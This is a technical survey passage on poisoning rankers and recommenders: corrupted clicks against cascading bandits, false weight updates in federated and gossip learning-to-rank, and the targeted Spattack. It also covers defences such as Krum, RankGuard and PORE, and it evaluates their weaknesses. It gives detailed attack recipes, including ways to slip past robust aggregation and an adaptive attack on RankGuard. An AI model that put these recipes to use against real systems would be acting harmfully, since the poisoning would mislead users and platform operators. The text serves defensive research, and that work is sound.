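The entry for FAR without false clicks assumes that the operator has set F to zero. CascadeRKC is missing because its bound also multiplies all the other terms by C, so knowing C does not improve the order of the bound over CascadeRAC's.

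Lykouris and colleagues proved that any learner that is optimal on honest data must have some regret that grows in proportion to C, even if it knows C. The differences in the last column are still large. For 500 items and lists of ten, each false session adds about 10 lost clicks to CascadeCBARBAR's bound, 500 to M²UCB-V's and 250,000 to FAR's, before constant factors. The first three bounds show how regret grows over time, but they guarantee almost nothing on a catalogue of this size.

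None of these algorithms makes a fixed share of fake users harmless. If 1% of visitors are fake, F grows with T, and so does every bound in the table. With a million visits and the two products from the earlier example, 1% means 10,000 fake users, and FAR is proven to lose at most about 90,000 clicks. That guarantee is useful when an attack could otherwise cause 500,000 lost clicks, but the loss per visit does not shrink as traffic grows.

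### Tests on Yelp, MovieLens and LastFM

Ghaffari and colleagues ran simulations with 529 restaurants from Yelp, 500 films from MovieLens and 500 artists from the music site LastFM. They derived click rates from the average ratings and showed lists of ten items over 40,000 rounds. The attacker inverted every click record in up to 25% of the rounds, all at the start.

In what the paper calls representative experiments, M²UCB-V had 97.35% less regret than CascadeUCB-V, an unprotected ranker, and 91.60% less than CascadeRAC. It also had 98.41% less regret than CascadeCBARBAR and 99.60% less than FTRL, a general method for both random and hostile feedback. The experiments did not include FORC.

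M²UCB-V had the lowest regret on Yelp and MovieLens at every corruption level from 5% to 25%. On LastFM, CascadeRAC was slightly better from 20% upwards. Without corruption, M²UCB-V was among the best rankers and CascadeRAC was the worst. CascadeCBARBAR has the smallest corruption term in the table of bounds, yet the unprotected CascadeUCB-V beat it in several settings, so the bounds are a poor guide to performance over 40,000 rounds.

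The results do not support the theory behind M²UCB-V either. 5% corruption means 2,000 false sessions, and a copy tuned to that number would need 20,000 records for each of 500 items before it began ranking. Even if every user examined all ten places, collecting them would take a million rounds. Any good result within 40,000 rounds must therefore come from copies tuned to far less corruption, or from settings other than the published ones.

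CascadeUCB-V uses a plain average and a similar bonus for uncertainty. The medians do not remove false clicks, so something else must explain why M²UCB-V did so much better, perhaps the forced exploration or the switching between copies. Ghaffari and colleagues did not test these parts separately.

The simulated attack is also easy to spot. If a user clicked nothing, the inverted record shows clicks on all ten items, which is impossible under the cascade model. An operator could discard such sessions without any special algorithm.

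### Can every low-regret ranker be fooled cheaply?

These bounds seem to contradict results on attacks. List poisoning, which changes what users see, can fool any low-regret ranker when there is a single best list, using a budget that grows sublinearly with the number of rounds, T. A similar result holds for false feedback. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) explains that if a bandit has regret R without attacks, an attacker with a budget proportional to R can make its regret grow linearly with T, so a logarithmic budget is enough against a bandit with logarithmic regret.

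The learner cannot distinguish manipulated clicks from genuine clicks with the same pattern. Suppose users click on item A 50% of the time and on B 40% of the time. Whenever the learner shows A, the attacker erases two in five of its clicks, so A's rate appears to be 30% and B looks better by 10 percentage points. If the learner loses at most 1,000 clicks over a million rounds when B really is better by that much, it can show A at most 10,000 times. The attacker therefore erases only about 2,000 clicks, while the learner loses about 99,000 by showing B in the remaining rounds.

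This attack depends on the attacker seeing which item the learner shows before deciding what to falsify. If the learner chooses partly at random, an attacker who has to decide in advance must prepare to falsify A's clicks in every round, not just those in which the learner shows A, to have the same effect. A learner that makes no random choices lacks this protection, because an attacker who knows its records can predict the next item.

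The two sides also count the budget differently. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) counts only changes to the item the learner showed, which come to 2,000 in the example. Lykouris and colleagues count the largest change the attacker prepared for any item, shown or not, a difference that *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) also points out. By their count, the same attack totals about 200,000, since users would click on A in about 500,000 rounds if the learner always showed it. A defence that guarantees regret in proportion to C could then lose 99,000 clicks without breaking its guarantee.

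Whether the learner knows the attacker's budget, C, also matters. Wang and colleagues prove that widening each item's confidence interval by C/N, where N is the item's number of records, keeps regret on the order of L log T/Δ + LC. FAR uses the same correction. The bound holds even if the attacker sees each choice first, and no algorithm can avoid the LC term against such an attacker. The learner outlasts the attack by continuing to test items that look poor. This is consistent with the attack theorem because the extra testing adds enough regret on honest data that the low-budget attack would need more than C.

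A learner that does not know C has weaker guarantees. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) studied learners that choose one item at a time using its features, for which the best possible regret on honest data is of order √T. It proved that any learner close to this optimum can suffer linear regret once C reaches about √T, or 1,000 for a million rounds. A learner that accepts more regret on honest data, such as T^0.75, may withstand larger attacks. Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off for learners that do not use features. Such learners can achieve regret of order √T + C², ignoring the dependence on the number of items, but they cannot achieve regret that is logarithmic in T plus any fixed power of C.

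The impossibility result of Wang and colleagues rules out the regret bound claimed for M²UCB-V, L log T/Δ + LC, when the attacker sees the list before acting. The result applies because a list with one place is an ordinary bandit problem and M²UCB-V is not given C. Three of the researchers who developed M²UCB-V also wrote the impossibility paper with Wang. The main text by Ghaffari and colleagues lets the attacker act after seeing the list, but the appendix assumes that the attacker fixed the false records in advance. That assumption avoids the contradiction but does not repair the argument about medians.

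CascadeRAC has the same mismatch. Xie and colleagues describe an attacker who sees the list and the clicks before acting, but their proof assumes the false clicks are independent of which copy made the list. Each copy chooses items by a fixed rule, so an attacker who has followed every round could often work out which copy was in use. With a million rounds and C = 1,000, CascadeRKC would use its slow copy in about 1,000 rounds. The attacker could use the whole budget on those rounds and falsify nearly all the feedback the slow copy learns from, whereas independent false clicks would affect only about one of them.

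*Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) considers an attacker who acts after seeing the recommendation more realistic, because a malicious user sees a recommendation before responding to it. Click-farm workers do see the list before they click, but they must open a session first, and even leaving without a click adds a record. They cannot choose which of FORC's levels their session is assigned to. FORC's limit on the number of fakes at each slow level should therefore still hold, although Golrezaei and colleagues formally assume that fake users decide what to click before the ranking appears. FORC's guarantee does not cover a browser extension or an insider, either of which can wait for a suitable list and then alter a real user's session.

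## Poisoned updates when users train a ranker together

Some organisations can't pool their search data, such as hospitals that want a common ranker for finding patients with a rare condition. Federated online learning to rank lets them train one together, with each client sending a central server only its trained copy of the ranker. The operator therefore can't check click histories for fake users, and a malicious client can send false weights without clicking on anything.

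Wang and Zuccon use the following procedure. The server sends the current ranker to every client. Each client runs five searches, trains its copy on the resulting clicks and returns the new weights. The server then averages them:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\sum_{u}\frac{N_u}{\sum_{v}N_v}\,\theta_t^{u}$$

Here θᵘ is the set of model weights from client u, and N is the number of searches used to train them. N was always five in these experiments, but a real client could overstate it. If nine clients each report five searches and a tenth claims 45, the tenth gets half the total weight.

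The clients train with Pairwise Differentiable Gradient Descent, the method described earlier for online search rankers. After each search, a client changes its weights by

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\sum_{(i,j)}\rho_{ij}\,\nabla P(d_i\succ d_j)$$

The sum covers every pair of a clicked document i and an unclicked document j that the user probably saw. P is the probability that the ranker places i above j, ρ is the correction for position bias and η is the step size.

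Decentralised training uses the same method without a server. In gossip learning, each user's device, called a node, sends its ranker to a few random others, which mix it into their own. Gregoriadis and colleagues simulated 100 nodes that each sent their ranker to seven others after every search session. No node sees all the rankers at once, so none can notice that 20 of them look odd.

### Four kinds of false update

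The simplest attack poisons the training data. Wang and Zuccon reverse the perfect user's behaviour, so that the attacker clicks on documents of grades 0 to 4 with probabilities of 1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and never stops early. The attacker's client then trains normally on these clicks. The simulated attacker knows every document's true grade, but a real one would have to guess, for instance by assuming that the documents currently ranked highest are relevant.

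The other attacks falsify the weights directly. One of them, called Little Is Enough, hides a small shift within the normal variation between honest clients. For each weight, the attacker calculates the average μ and standard deviation σ of honest values and sends

$$\mu-z\sigma$$

with z small enough that the result looks ordinary. A rule that discards outliers may then keep the false value and throw away honest ones.

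A reversed-gradient attack pushes the ranker away from what it would learn from honest clicks. In Gregoriadis and colleagues' version, the attacker knows the victim's current ranker, trains a copy on one search session, and applies the resulting change in reverse at ten times its size. If the victim averages this model equally with its own, this undoes the equivalent of about five honest training steps.

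The fourth attack, devised by Fang and colleagues in 2020, is tuned to the rule by which the server combines updates. The attacker estimates which weights honest training would raise and which it would lower, then moves each one the opposite way:

$$\theta_{\text{false}}=\theta_{\text{global}}+\lambda s,\qquad s=-\operatorname{sign}(\mu-\theta_{\text{global}})$$

The attacker looks for the λ that does the most damage while the server's rule still accepts the update. An attacker with full knowledge computes μ from every client's honest update, while one with partial knowledge uses only the updates that the malicious clients would have sent if they had behaved honestly.

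### Why noisy clicks help the attacker

Wang and Zuccon tested federations of ten clients, one to four of them malicious, over 10,000 rounds. They used the MQ2007, MSLR-WEB10K and Yahoo datasets and a smaller version of Istella, and simulated perfect, navigational and informational users. Ten clients could represent a group of hospitals, but the results may not carry over to a search engine with millions of phones.

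Without a defence, the damage from reversed clicks depended on how the honest users clicked. Two malicious clients were enough to harm the ranker significantly when honest users were navigational or informational, but it took more when honest users clicked perfectly. Informational users were the easiest to overwhelm on all four datasets.

A simple calculation suggests that attackers can cancel honest clicks with a smaller share of clients when honest users click less selectively. If they see both documents, perfect users are 100 percentage points more likely to click on a grade-4 document than on a grade-0 one. The difference is 90 points for navigational users and 50 for informational users, while attackers are 100 points less likely to click on the grade-4 document. If every client has equal influence, false clicks cancel honest ones when attackers make up 50% of clients with perfect users,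 47% with navigational users and 33% with informational users. The real thresholds differ because users stop at different points and the training method weights positions. Navigational users often leave after one good result, so each of their searches yields fewer comparisons than an attacker's.

Little Is Enough did less harm than reversed clicks in every case except Yahoo with perfect users and four attackers. Wang and Zuccon therefore didn't test it against any defence, even though it was designed to get past defences.

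### Combining updates more cautiously

A server can limit the damage by replacing the average of the clients' updates with a more robust rule. Suppose eight honest clients send updates of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 for one weight, while two attackers each send −100. The plain average is −16.4. A trimmed mean drops the two highest and two lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 3.5. The median is also 3.5. The average of the honest updates is 4.5, so both rules remove most of the error.

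The attackers can get the same 3.5 by sending 1 instead of −100. Extreme values gain them nothing under these rules, but any pair of low values moves the result a little. If the honest values were twice as far apart, the error would double, which is another reason noisy clicks make attacks easier.

Krum compares each client's weights as a whole. For n clients, of which m may be malicious, it adds up the distances from each update to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest total. Multi-Krum instead averages the n − m updates with the smallest totals.

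Attackers who work together can exploit Krum by sending identical updates, since the distance between these is zero. Suppose there are ten clients, every two honest updates are 1 unit apart, and the false updates are equally far from all the honest ones. The false updates can then win at the following distances:

| Malicious clients out of 10 | Neighbours that Krum counts | Greatest distance at which a false update can win |
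|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

With four attackers, each false update has three neighbours at distance zero, so only one distance counts against it. Noisy clicks push honest updates further apart, which increases all the distances in the last column.

Against reversed clicks, Wang and Zuccon found that the best rule depended on the data and the number of attackers:

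| Rule | Where it helped | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | Most cases with 20% or more attackers | MQ2007 with informational users; 10% attackers, except on Istella; WEB10K with informational users and 40% attackers |
| Multi-Krum | Perfect users, about as much as Krum; navigational users with up to 30% attackers, slightly more than Krum | Informational users, where it did worse than Krum |
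| Trimmed mean | 20% to 30% attackers, but less than Krum | Informational users with many attackers |
| Median | 20% to 30% attackers, about as much as the trimmed mean | Informational users with 30% or 40% attackers |

On MQ2007, however, the trimmed mean and the median did better than Krum and Multi-Krum. Fang's attack, in which the attackers know the aggregation rule, did more damage than reversed clicks, and it worked better against Krum and Multi-Krum than against the trimmed mean and the median. An operator who chose Krum because it stopped false clicks would therefore be more exposed to attackers who know the rule.

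Knowing every honest update helped the attackers in Fang's study when they controlled one or two clients. With three or four, they could learn almost as much from their own clients' data. Keeping honest updates secret from other clients therefore adds little protection against attackers who control that many.

### What the rules cost when nobody attacks

Krum discards nine of ten updates in every round, so the server learns from five searches instead of 50. Wang and Zuccon ran all four rules without any attackers and found that Krum and the median made the ranker worse than plain averaging did. In their closing summary, they also warn about the trimmed mean. An operator rarely knows whether an attack is under way, so it may have to accept a worse ranker all the time. With one attacker in ten, Krum usually harmed the ranker more than it protected it.

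Wang (2024), in *Effective and Secure Federated Online Learning to Rank*, reports similar results for the datasets that the earlier paper left out. The thesis also examines honest clients with different data. Mixing perfect, navigational and informational users did not significantly affect plain averaging, but the ranker became much worse when each client had documents of only one relevance grade. Honest updates would then point in different directions, and Krum could easily mistake a client with unusual data for an attacker. Wang did not test the robust rules under these conditions.

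If the operator later identifies a malicious client, it may want to remove that client's influence. Retraining from the start would be slow and would require the other clients to search again. Wang proposes a faster method that uses stored updates from the remaining clients, and tests it by having the departing client send poisoned updates, since the damage should disappear if the removal succeeds.

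### RankGuard: testing a model on one's own clicks

Gossip learning makes robust averaging harder. If 20% of the nodes in a network are attackers, a node that collects seven models at a time will get at least two from attackers in about 42% of its batches. Attackers will supply a majority of the models in about 3.3% of batches, or about ten in every 300.

Gregoriadis and colleagues found that, with perfect users on WEB30K, 20 nodes that reversed their clicks lowered the honest nodes' average nDCG@10 from 0.42 to 0.09 after 30,000 search sessions, or 300 per node. The same share of attackers did little harm to Wang and Zuccon's federation when users clicked perfectly. A likely reason is that the federated server restarts every client from the common ranker and gives each a tenth of the weight, while a gossip node that averages equally takes half of its ranker from whichever node last sent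 it an update.

Their defence, RankGuard, makes no comparison between senders. Each node keeps a record of its own past searches and clicks, and uses them to test any model it receives. For each past session q, it calculates how well a ranker θ explains the clicks:

$$S(q,\theta)=\sum_{(i,j)}\rho_{ij}\log P(d_i\succ d_j\mid\theta)$$

The score is higher if the ranker would probably have placed the clicked documents above the ones the user skipped. The weight ρ corrects for position bias in the same way as in training.

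The node subtracts its own ranker's score from the received model's score in every session. From the average difference X̄, the standard deviation s and the number of sessions n, it computes the statistic used in a t-test, and turns this into a mixing weight α:

$$t=\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar X}{s},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4t}},\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{own}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{received}}$$

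Suppose the received model scores an average of 0.02 lower per session, with a standard deviation of 0.2. After 100 sessions, t is −1 and the node gives the model a weight of 1.8%. After four sessions, t is −0.2 and the weight is 31%, so a new user has much less protection.

If the two models explain the clicks equally well, t is zero and the weight α is one half. This contradicts Gregoriadis and colleagues' statement that α stays near zero when the evidence is weak. A false model can therefore supply half of the new ranker if it explains past clicks as well as the user's own model does.

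### How it compares with five other defences

The tests compared RankGuard with three defences based on statistics and two based on trusted data. CS pulls each model towards the centre of the batch before averaging, GTS discards the models furthest from the centre, and CWTM takes a trimmed mean. All three were given the true share of attackers. FLTrust and ZenoPS retrain the node's own ranker on its click history, then check whether the received model moves in a similar direction. The table gives nDCG@10 on WEB30K with perfect users and 20% attackers.

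| Defence | Reversed clicks | Little Is Enough | Reversed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.089 | 0.245 | 0.219 |
| CS | 0.366 | 0.247 | 0.240 |
| GTS | 0.347 | 0.128 | 0.240 |
| CWTM | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.228 |
| FLTrust | 0.403 | 0.400 | 0.317 |
| ZenoPS | 0.374 | 0.379 | 0.308 |
| RankGuard | 0.404 | 0.391 | 0.392 |

A node that trained alone reached 0.326, while one that always recognised attackers and averaged equally with the remaining nodes reached 0.415. RankGuard therefore kept most of the benefit of cooperation under all three attacks. Under the reversed-gradient attack, every other defence left users worse off than training alone.

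GTS and CWTM did worse against Little Is Enough than no defence, which is what the attack is designed to achieve. Gregoriadis and colleagues argue that the attack amounts to little more than random noise in their simulation, because honest nodes stay close to one another. That is hard to reconcile with an undefended score of 0.245, or 0.123 when users are informational.

Across four datasets, three types of user and these three attacks, there are 36 comparisons. RankGuard has the highest score in 26 of them, ties for first in two and loses eight. Five of the losses are under reversed clicks:

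| Data and users | Training alone | Attackers always recognised | RankGuard | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ2007, informational | 0.364 | 0.441 | 0.399 | 0.428 (CWTM) |
| Yahoo, perfect | 0.678 | 0.712 | 0.691 | 0.703 (GTS and CS) |
| Yahoo, navigational | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.676 | 0.686 (GTS) |
| Yahoo, informational | 0.615 | 0.699 | 0.622 | 0.677 (CS) |
| Istella, informational | 0.287 | 0.531 | 0.303 | 0.429 (CS) |

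The other three are under the Little Is Enough attack. Two are narrow, on WEB30K and Istella with perfect users. The third is again on Istella with informational users, where RankGuard scored 0.274, slightly below training alone.

In the two worst cases in the table, RankGuard gained less than a tenth of what cooperation could have offered. Gregoriadis and colleagues don't explain the Istella result. The cause may be that each node tests models on the same clicks it trained on. If many of those clicks were mistakes, the node's own ranker has partly learned the mistakes, and a better ranker from another node will seem worse when tested on those clicks. A node could hold out some sessions for testing, but it would then learn from fewer clicks.

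With perfect users, RankGuard's nDCG@10 ended near 0.4 whether attackers made up none or half of the network. With navigational users and a reversed-gradient attack, however, it leveled off at about 0.25 when half the nodes were malicious. A small neural ranker gave similar results to the linear one but needed 1.5 to 3 times as many sessions.

The paper reports that RankGuard is up to 62 times faster than FLTrust and ZenoPS. This comparison does not cover the statistical rules, which need little computation. With a linear ranker and 1,000 past sessions, RankGuard checks a model in 0.13 seconds and the other two take about 8. RankGuard is faster because it only scores old results, while they retrain on them. A node in the simulation receives about seven models for every search it makes, so checking them takes roughly one second per search with RankGuard and nearly a minute with either of the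 others. With a neural ranker, RankGuard is about 11 times faster.

### An attacker who knows the user's history

Gregoriadis and colleagues also built an adaptive attack on RankGuard. The attacker knows the victim's ranker and full click history, so it can calculate α for any model before sending it. The attacker first trains a model to fit the victim's past clicks extremely well, then moves it as far in a harmful direction as it can while keeping α high.

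The attack made users with RankGuard do worse than users who trained alone, partly because the victim also began to reject honest models. Honest models can't meet the standard set by a model that fits past clicks too well.

The proposed remedy is to test each model on a random 20% of the history, so that the attacker can't calculate α exactly. After 17,500 sessions, this version reached an nDCG@10 above 0.4, compared with 0.28 for the original. However, the attacker's models received more weight than honest ones for about the first 12,000 sessions, or 120 per node. Someone who makes three searches a day would be exposed for 40 days.

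An attacker could adapt again by choosing a model that scores well on average over many random samples of the history. Gregoriadis and colleagues describe no such attack, so it is too early to say that random testing defeats an attacker who knows this much. But few attackers would, since the clicks never leave the user's device.

A node needs much less history to defend against a weaker attacker. In a separate test with perfect clicks, a node learned to reject a reversed gradient of normal size after about 40 sessions, and one ten times that size after ten sessions.

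### What a user's history cannot reveal

All of these attacks are untargeted. RankGuard argues that its test is hard to pass without helping the user. That may be true on average, but a model can help with most searches and still promote one company's pages.

Suppose a user has only searched for recipes. An attacker takes a good, honest ranker and raises the weight it gives to an address format that appears only on certain medical sites. No document in the user's history has that format, so the altered ranker scores the same as the original on every past session. If the honest ranker would have received a weight of 95%, the altered one receives 95% too. The user won't notice anything until they search for medical advice. The attacker can do this without seeing the user's history by picking a feature that rarely occurs in most people's searches.

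The attack can also affect the click history indirectly. An attacker can't edit a user's past clicks, but users can click only on documents that the ranker showed them. If a poisoned ranker hides good documents during the first weeks, the history from those weeks contains no evidence that they are good.

RankGuard's proof that training converges does not cover attackers. It assumes that the mixing weight has the same average and variance for every pair of nodes, but a working defence must give malicious senders lower weights than honest ones. The design also assumes that each node receives updates from a random sample of the network, so someone could defeat it simply by registering thousands of nodes.

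### Federated recommenders and the items few people choose

In a federated recommender, users keep their own vectors on their devices and share only changes to the item vectors. Most users have interacted with very few items, so they send no changes for the rest. If the server counted these missing changes as zeros and took the median over all clients, the result would be zero for nearly every item. The server must therefore combine the updates for each item separately, using only the clients that sent one.

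Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* that attackers can easily dominate the updates for unpopular items, because few honest clients send any. In the Steam data on video games, 97% of items have fewer than 200 interactions. If 5% of clients are malicious, up to 197 of them can send updates for any one item. They can therefore form a majority of the clients updating almost any item, even though honest clients outnumber them 19 to one overall. Taking the median of the updates, which in theory withstands nearly 50% attackers, can then fail for individual items.

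The attackers can't capture every game at once without standing out. Steam users have interacted with 31 games on average. If each of the 197 attackers also sends updates for only 31 games, they can send about 6,100 updates in total. Outvoting ten honest users on a game takes 11 updates, so the attackers could capture about 550 games with ten honest users each, or a tenth of the catalogue. An attacker promoting a single obscure game needs only a handful of clients.

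### Spattack: promoting an item to one group

Yan, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe a targeted attack of this kind in *Spattack*. (Zhang and colleagues used the same name for their untargeted attack.) The attacker wants an item recommended to some users and hidden from everyone else, for example to sell supplements to older people without attracting complaints from the young. The attacker picks a few items that suggest membership of the group, such as medicines and canes, and targets the users who have interacted with all of them.

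Malicious clients can't see anyone's user vector, but the server sends them all the item vectors, which they use to invent plausible users. Some invented users like the chosen items (the medicines and canes) and items with similar vectors, while the rest like random items. The attack pushes the two sets apart so that they are easier to treat differently. The clients then calculate a change to the target item's vector that raises its score for the first set and lowers it for the second. They also move the vector closer to those of the chosen items, and adjust the balance between the two goals as training goes on.

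The results below show how many users saw the target item in their recommendations, among those who had not already chosen it.

| Data set | Malicious clients | Target users, top 5 | Other users, top 5 | Other users, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 0.2% (about 2) | 100% | 6.3% | 38.4% |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.1% (about 6) | 100% | 3.8% | 12.3% |
| Steam | 0.2% (7 or 8) | 100% | 6.3% | 57.7% |

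These few clients had far more effect than the fake profiles in the earlier experiments on central recommenders. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but the attackers' kind of access probably explains the gap. A fake profile can shift an item's vector only through the operator's training, while a malicious client sends the shift directly in every round it joins.

The percentages make the attack look more selective than it is. In the comparison with other attacks on Steam, all the figures for target users are multiples of 1/61, so the group probably had 61 members. The 6.3% of other users would then be about 230 people, almost four times the size of the group. The item appeared in the top ten for more than 2,000 people outside the group. Some older attacks were much less selective, and on MovieLens-1M two of them put the item in every user's top five.

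Ordinary quality checks would not reveal the attack. On MovieLens-1M, the share of users whose top ten included an item they really chose was 7.83% without the attack and 7.85% with it.

Yan and colleagues tested seven defences. Taking the median of clients' updates weakened the attack on the two MovieLens datasets, where each item has more honest users to offset the attackers. It stopped working once about 1% of clients were malicious, and it made the recommendations noticeably worse. Another defence, Bulyan, sometimes strengthened the attack. Yan and colleagues suggest that it filtered out the few honest updates an unpopular item receives, so the false ones dominated. They propose keeping the median update and a few of its nearest neighbours, but have not tested whether this would stop the attack.

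## How robustness of a recommended list differs from robustness of a class label

In experiments by Yan and colleagues, a handful of malicious clients put one item in the top five recommendations for every targeted user, while the usual measure of recommendation quality hardly changed. The recommender therefore looked robust by that measure, even though it failed completely when judged by the target item's position.

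There is less room for disagreement about what counts as robust in a classifier, because it gives each input a single label. If it labels a photo "cat" after training on clean data and still does so after training on poisoned data, it was robust on that photo. A recommender returns N items in order, so anyone measuring its robustness has to decide what about the list should stay the same.

### Four properties that can change separately

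One way to measure how much an attack changes a recommended list is to count the items that appear in the list both before and after the attack. Researchers often report this overlap as Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items in both lists divided by the number in at least one of them. Two lists of ten that share nine items have a Jaccard similarity of 9/11, or about 0.82.

Overlap ignores order. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes order into account by comparing the two lists at every depth d and giving more weight to the top:

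$$\text{RBO}(A,B)=(1-p)\sum_{d}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_{1:d}\cap B_{1:d}|}{d}$$

Here A with the subscript 1:d means the first d items of list A, and p, usually 0.9, controls how quickly the weight falls.

The other two properties are quality, which nDCG measures, and the place of a particular item, which matters most in a targeted attack. An attack can change any of the four and leave others almost unchanged. Suppose a shop shows a user the items A to J in that order, the user wants only B, and an attacker is promoting an item T. The table gives five possible results. RBO is calculated over only these ten places and rescaled so that identical lists score 1.

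| New list | Items in common | RBO | nDCG@10 | Place of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 | 1 | 0.63 | Not shown |
| Same items in reverse order | 10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Not shown |
| B still second, the other nine replaced | 1 | 0.21 | 0.63 | Not shown |
| T replaces J in tenth place | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 10 |
| T in first place, A to I one place lower | 9 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 1 |

Replacing nine of the ten items does not change nDCG, because B keeps its position. Putting T in tenth place barely changes the first three measures, even though the attacker has succeeded.

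Betello (2024), in *The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems*, trained two recommenders on data that included fake users. Some fake users chose items at random, and others chose popular items, unpopular items or items from a single genre. nDCG stayed relatively stable, but the similarity between the lists recommended with and without the fake users often fell to nearly zero.

*RobustMask* (2025) calls a search ranker certified top-K robust if an attacker cannot move any document from below position K into the top K by substituting words in it. This definition would suit targeted attacks better than overlap does. The guarantee applies to a ranker that is already trained, so it does not cover false training feedback.

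### PORE: a guarantee by majority vote

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, chose overlap and proved a guarantee for it. They call a recommender (e, r)-provably robust for a user u if

$$\min_{M'}\;|I_u\cap \mathcal{L}(M',u)|\ge r$$

M′ is the table of ratings after an attacker has added up to e fake users, and 𝓛 is the list of N items that user u then receives. I_u is a set of items to protect, which can be the list u would get without an attack or the items u really wants. The attacker may know everything about the recommender, and the fake users may rate any number of items in any way, but the attacker cannot change real users' ratings.

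PORE reaches this guarantee by voting. It draws s of the n users at random, trains an ordinary recommender on their ratings alone, and has it recommend N′ items to each of them, then repeats this with other random subsets. The item probability p is the share of all possible subsets whose recommender recommends the item to user u. The final list contains the N items with the highest probabilities. A subset that excludes u produces no recommendations for u, so no item probability can exceed s/n.

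A fake user can influence only the recommenders trained on subsets that include it. If most subsets contain no fake users, most votes stay the same no matter what false ratings the attacker chooses. The proof assumes the worst case, in which every recommender trained on a subset with fake users votes for whatever items the attacker wants.

The effect of those lost votes enters the theorem through one term, which can be written as

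$$\sigma=\frac{\binom{n+e-1}{s-1}-\binom{n-1}{s-1}}{\binom{n}{s}}$$

The top line counts the subsets that contain both user u and at least one fake, and the bottom line counts the subsets that contain no fakes. The division puts the attacker's votes on the same scale as the original item probabilities. For a platform with 1,000 real users, the values are:

| Users per subset | Fake users | Subsets with at least one fake | σ | Largest possible item probability |
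|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10% | 0.011 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 65% | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1% | 0.00009 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.5% | 0.0009 | 0.01 |

When each subset has 100 users, ten fake users can give a single item more votes than any honest item could have. Reducing the subsets to ten users makes σ less than a tenth of the largest possible item probability, so a guarantee is possible, but a recommender trained on only ten users is unlikely to be good.

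### Why a list of ten is easier to protect than one label

Even if ten fakes can outvote any honest item, PORE can still guarantee some robustness with subsets of 100, because an attacker has to lift ten other items above an item to push it out of a list of ten. There would be no such guarantee for a classifier, since one rival label is enough to change its answer.

The theorem uses this fact. If fewer than r protected items remain on the list, then at least N − r + 1 unprotected ones must have entered it. PORE therefore guarantees r items if the protected item with the r-th highest probability satisfies

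$$\underline{p}_{\,r}>\min\left(\bar p_{v}+\sigma,\;\;\min_{c}\frac{\bar p_{H_c}+N'\sigma}{c}\right)$$

apart from a tiny rounding term. Underlining marks a lower limit on a probability and a bar marks an upper limit. The item v is the weakest of the N − r + 1 strongest unprotected items, and H_c consists of the c weakest of these, whose probabilities are added together. The left-hand option inside the brackets considers one rival at a time. The right-hand option considers c rivals jointly, and divides the attacker's votes among them because each recommender can name only N′ items.

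In an example with subsets of 100 users, N = 10 and N′ = 1, half of the recommenders trained with user u's ratings recommend film A to u, and a fifth recommend film B. User u wants both films. The rest recommend films that u does not want, and no more than a tenth of these recommenders recommend any one of these films. The item probabilities are then 0.05 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.03 for all the unwanted films combined.

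With ten fakes, A passes the joint test. The unwanted films' 0.03 plus the attacker's 0.18 is 0.21, or 0.021 for each of ten films, which is less than A's 0.05. B fails because the attacker now needs to lift only nine unwanted films, and each gets 0.21/9, or about 0.023. PORE therefore guarantees one of the two wanted films, even though σ alone is larger than any item probability.

Researchers had already proved a similar guarantee for bagging, which trains many classifiers on random subsets of the data and takes a majority vote. Jia and colleagues adapted this to recommenders for comparison. The adapted proof checks each protected item against the single strongest rival, as one would for a label. In the example with only one fake, B would have to exceed 0.01 + 0.011 = 0.021, and it doesn't. Under PORE's joint test, B has to exceed only 0.041/9, which is less than 0.005, and it easily does.

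### Results and costs on MovieLens

Jia and colleagues tested PORE on three sets of film ratings, MovieLens-100k (943 users), MovieLens-1M (6,040 users) and the larger MovieLens-10M. They measured certified precision, the share of the ten recommended films guaranteed to be among those the user rated in data held back from training. PORE gave substantially higher guarantees than bagging on the two smaller datasets. On MovieLens-10M, a single fake user reduced bagging's guarantee to zero.

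Voting reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack. The table compares PORE's vote with a single recommender trained on all users, for item-based recommendation (which suggests films similar to those a user has rated) and for BPR.

| Data set | Method | Precision, single recommender | Precision, vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k | Item-based | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| MovieLens-100k | BPR | 35.0% | 35.2% |
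| MovieLens-1M | Item-based | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| MovieLens-1M | BPR | 32.4% | 36.3% |

These votes used subsets of 300 and 1,000 users, while the guarantees mostly used subsets of 200 and 500, so the comparison doesn't directly show the accuracy of the versions that received the guarantees. But Jia and colleagues report similar accuracy for different subset sizes in a separate test.

The larger drawback is computation. By default, PORE trains 100,000 recommenders because it needs that many to estimate the item probabilities closely. On MovieLens-10M, where each recommender takes longer to train, Jia and colleagues used only 1,000. They set the confidence limits so that the chance of a wrong guarantee for any user is at most 0.1%.

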